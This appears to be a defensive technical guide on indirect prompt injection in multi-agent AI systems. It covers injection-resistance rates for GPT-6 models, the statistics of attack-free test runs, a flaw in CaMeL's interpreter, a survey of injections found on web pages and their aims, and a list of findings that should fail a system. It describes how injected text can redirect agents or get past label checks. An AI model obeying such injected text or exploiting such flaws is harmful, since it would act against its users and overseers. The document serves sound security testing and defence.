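OpenAI publishes its models' success at resisting indirect injections generated by GPT-Red. Its September system card for GPT-6 Astra gives 99.79%, up from 96.23% for the previous generation. In October, the company published OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety update for two cheaper models. 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports the scores from that update as 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna. Subtracting each score from 100% gives the rate at which attacks got through, and TechRepublic reported the equivalent rates for GPT-5.6:

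| Model | Published | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
| :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | August 2026 | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | October 2026 | 4.20% |

GPT-6 Luna's scores suggest it is easier to fool than the Luna model it replaced, but OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards generally aren't directly comparable, so the difference may come from the tests. The difference is still a good reason to run one's own tests before changing a sub-agent's model.

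GPT-6 Astra's result is a large improvement, but OpenAI trained the model with the same automated approach it used for the test, so some of the gain may be specific to attacks of that kind. In its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. Builders who tune a defence against known attacks should likewise reserve some attacks for testing.

These figures describe a model, not a system of several agents with particular tools. A rate of 0.21% is about one success in 476 attacks. That is close to the 1-in-500 leak rate that could expose a company's data within days, although the comparison assumes that every query contains an attack.

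### What no successes in 949 runs means

With multi-CaMeL in place, no attack succeeded on any model in the 949 attacked runs. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each run has the same chance $p$ of a successful attack, independently of the others, the chance of no successful attacks in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. At a true rate of 0.1%, for example, the chance of no successful attacks in 949 runs is 39%.

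The upper end of the standard 95% confidence interval is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

For 949 runs, this gives 0.39%, or about one success in 257 attacks. (Using 5% in place of 2.5% gives a one-sided limit of 0.32%, close to the well-known shortcut $3/n$.)

| Runs with no successful attack | Upper limit on the true rate |
| :- | :- |
| 5 | 52% |
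| 50 | 7.1% |
| 949 | 0.39% |
| 3,700 | 0.10% |

The five attacks on the OMNI-LEAK system could all have failed even if the true success rate were about one in two. The argument that the database agent's planner never sees the injected text is a stronger reason to trust the result.

Even an upper limit of 0.39% is optimistic, because the 949 runs aren't independent. They repeatedly combine the same 97 tasks and 35 attacker goals, mostly in similar words. In the extreme case where a run's outcome depended only on the attacker's goal, the test would amount to 35 trials, and the upper limit would be 10%. Adding new goals and more varied attacks would tighten the limit more than repeating the same ones.

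The calculation also covers only attacks like those in the test. It treats them as a random sample, whereas an attacker looks for text that works. However many standard attacks fail, the result does not limit how often text adapted to the system could succeed.

### Why a guarantee is a different kind of evidence

The argument for opaque variables covers texts that nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't depend on their wording, but it holds only if the code does what the argument assumes. A measured rate can't support a claim about unforeseen texts, but it reflects the system as it runs, including any mistakes in the code.

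CaMeL's interpreter breaks that assumption when it treats text as trusted after a program has inserted an untrusted value into it, a fault that Garby and colleagues noted. In a multi-agent system, this fault could let an applicant's words pass a check that examines only labels and enter a sub-agent's instructions. An attacker who found the fault could exploit it repeatedly. A set of standard attacks might never reveal it, because no planner wrote such a program or because the model ignored the injected text.

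The enforcing code therefore needs its own tests, which don't depend on whether a model obeys an instruction. For each rule, the tester writes calls that the program must refuse, including calls with values that have passed through each operation the program allows, such as joining text or reading an item from a list. The tester then disables the rule and confirms that the test fails, because a test that still passes isn't checking the rule. Crashes, timeouts and missing labels need the same tests, and the program should refuse the call in each case.

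The two kinds of evidence also call for different reactions to a successful attack. If a filter lets through one attack in 10,000, that may be the rate its builder expected. If a system that is supposed to prevent new tool calls makes even a single one in 10,000 runs, an assumption behind its guarantee is false. The builder has to find out which assumption failed before relying on the guarantee again, because an attacker who knows the cause may be able to repeat the attack at will.

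### Injections on the public web

Laboratory rates describe what happens after an agent encounters an attack. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) examined how often agents might encounter attacks on ordinary websites. They searched about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed the subject.

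Researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 web pages, or about one page in 124,000. An agent that read 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day would encounter an injected page about every four months. The injections were on only 285 hosts. Site operators had placed about 81% of the injections, and visitors' comments accounted for less than 2%.

To learn what injections are for, the researchers added more examples from two search services for internet-connected computers, bringing the total to 15,387. Some had more than one aim:

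| Aim | Injections |
| :- | :- |
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI agent | 3,096 |
| Change its task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Much of this is a dispute between websites and the programs that copy them. Injections with the aims that matter most for a system with tools were rare, although 157 of the disruptive ones tried to make an agent run commands such as deleting data. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised web pages. They followed the injections in up to 8% of cases when they received plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure.

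Khodayari and colleagues probably missed many of the more careful attacks. They searched for known phrases, which won't find an injection written as a false error message. This method partly explains why 99% of the injections they found directly told the model to change its task. The archive they searched also leaves out emails, support tickets and company databases, where someone attacking a particular business would be more likely to leave text. The rarity of injections on the web is therefore not a good reason to lower the standard for tests, and a month without known attacks in production is not good evidence that the defences work.

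### Findings that should fail a system

Some results call for a repair before the system handles real data, however low its average attack rate:

- Free text from a tool appears in the instructions to a sub-agent, even if the sub-agent ignored it.
- A planner that should see only variable names receives the contents of one.
- A script in place of a sub-agent can trigger a call that the plan or the permissions exclude.
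- A tool call goes ahead when the checking program crashes or a value has no label.
- After one agent refuses an action or the program blocks it, another agent carries it out.
- A password or access token appears in any model's context.
- Private data leaves through a link, an image address or an error message that no rule covers.
- The logs don't show what each model received, so nobody can rule out the other failures.
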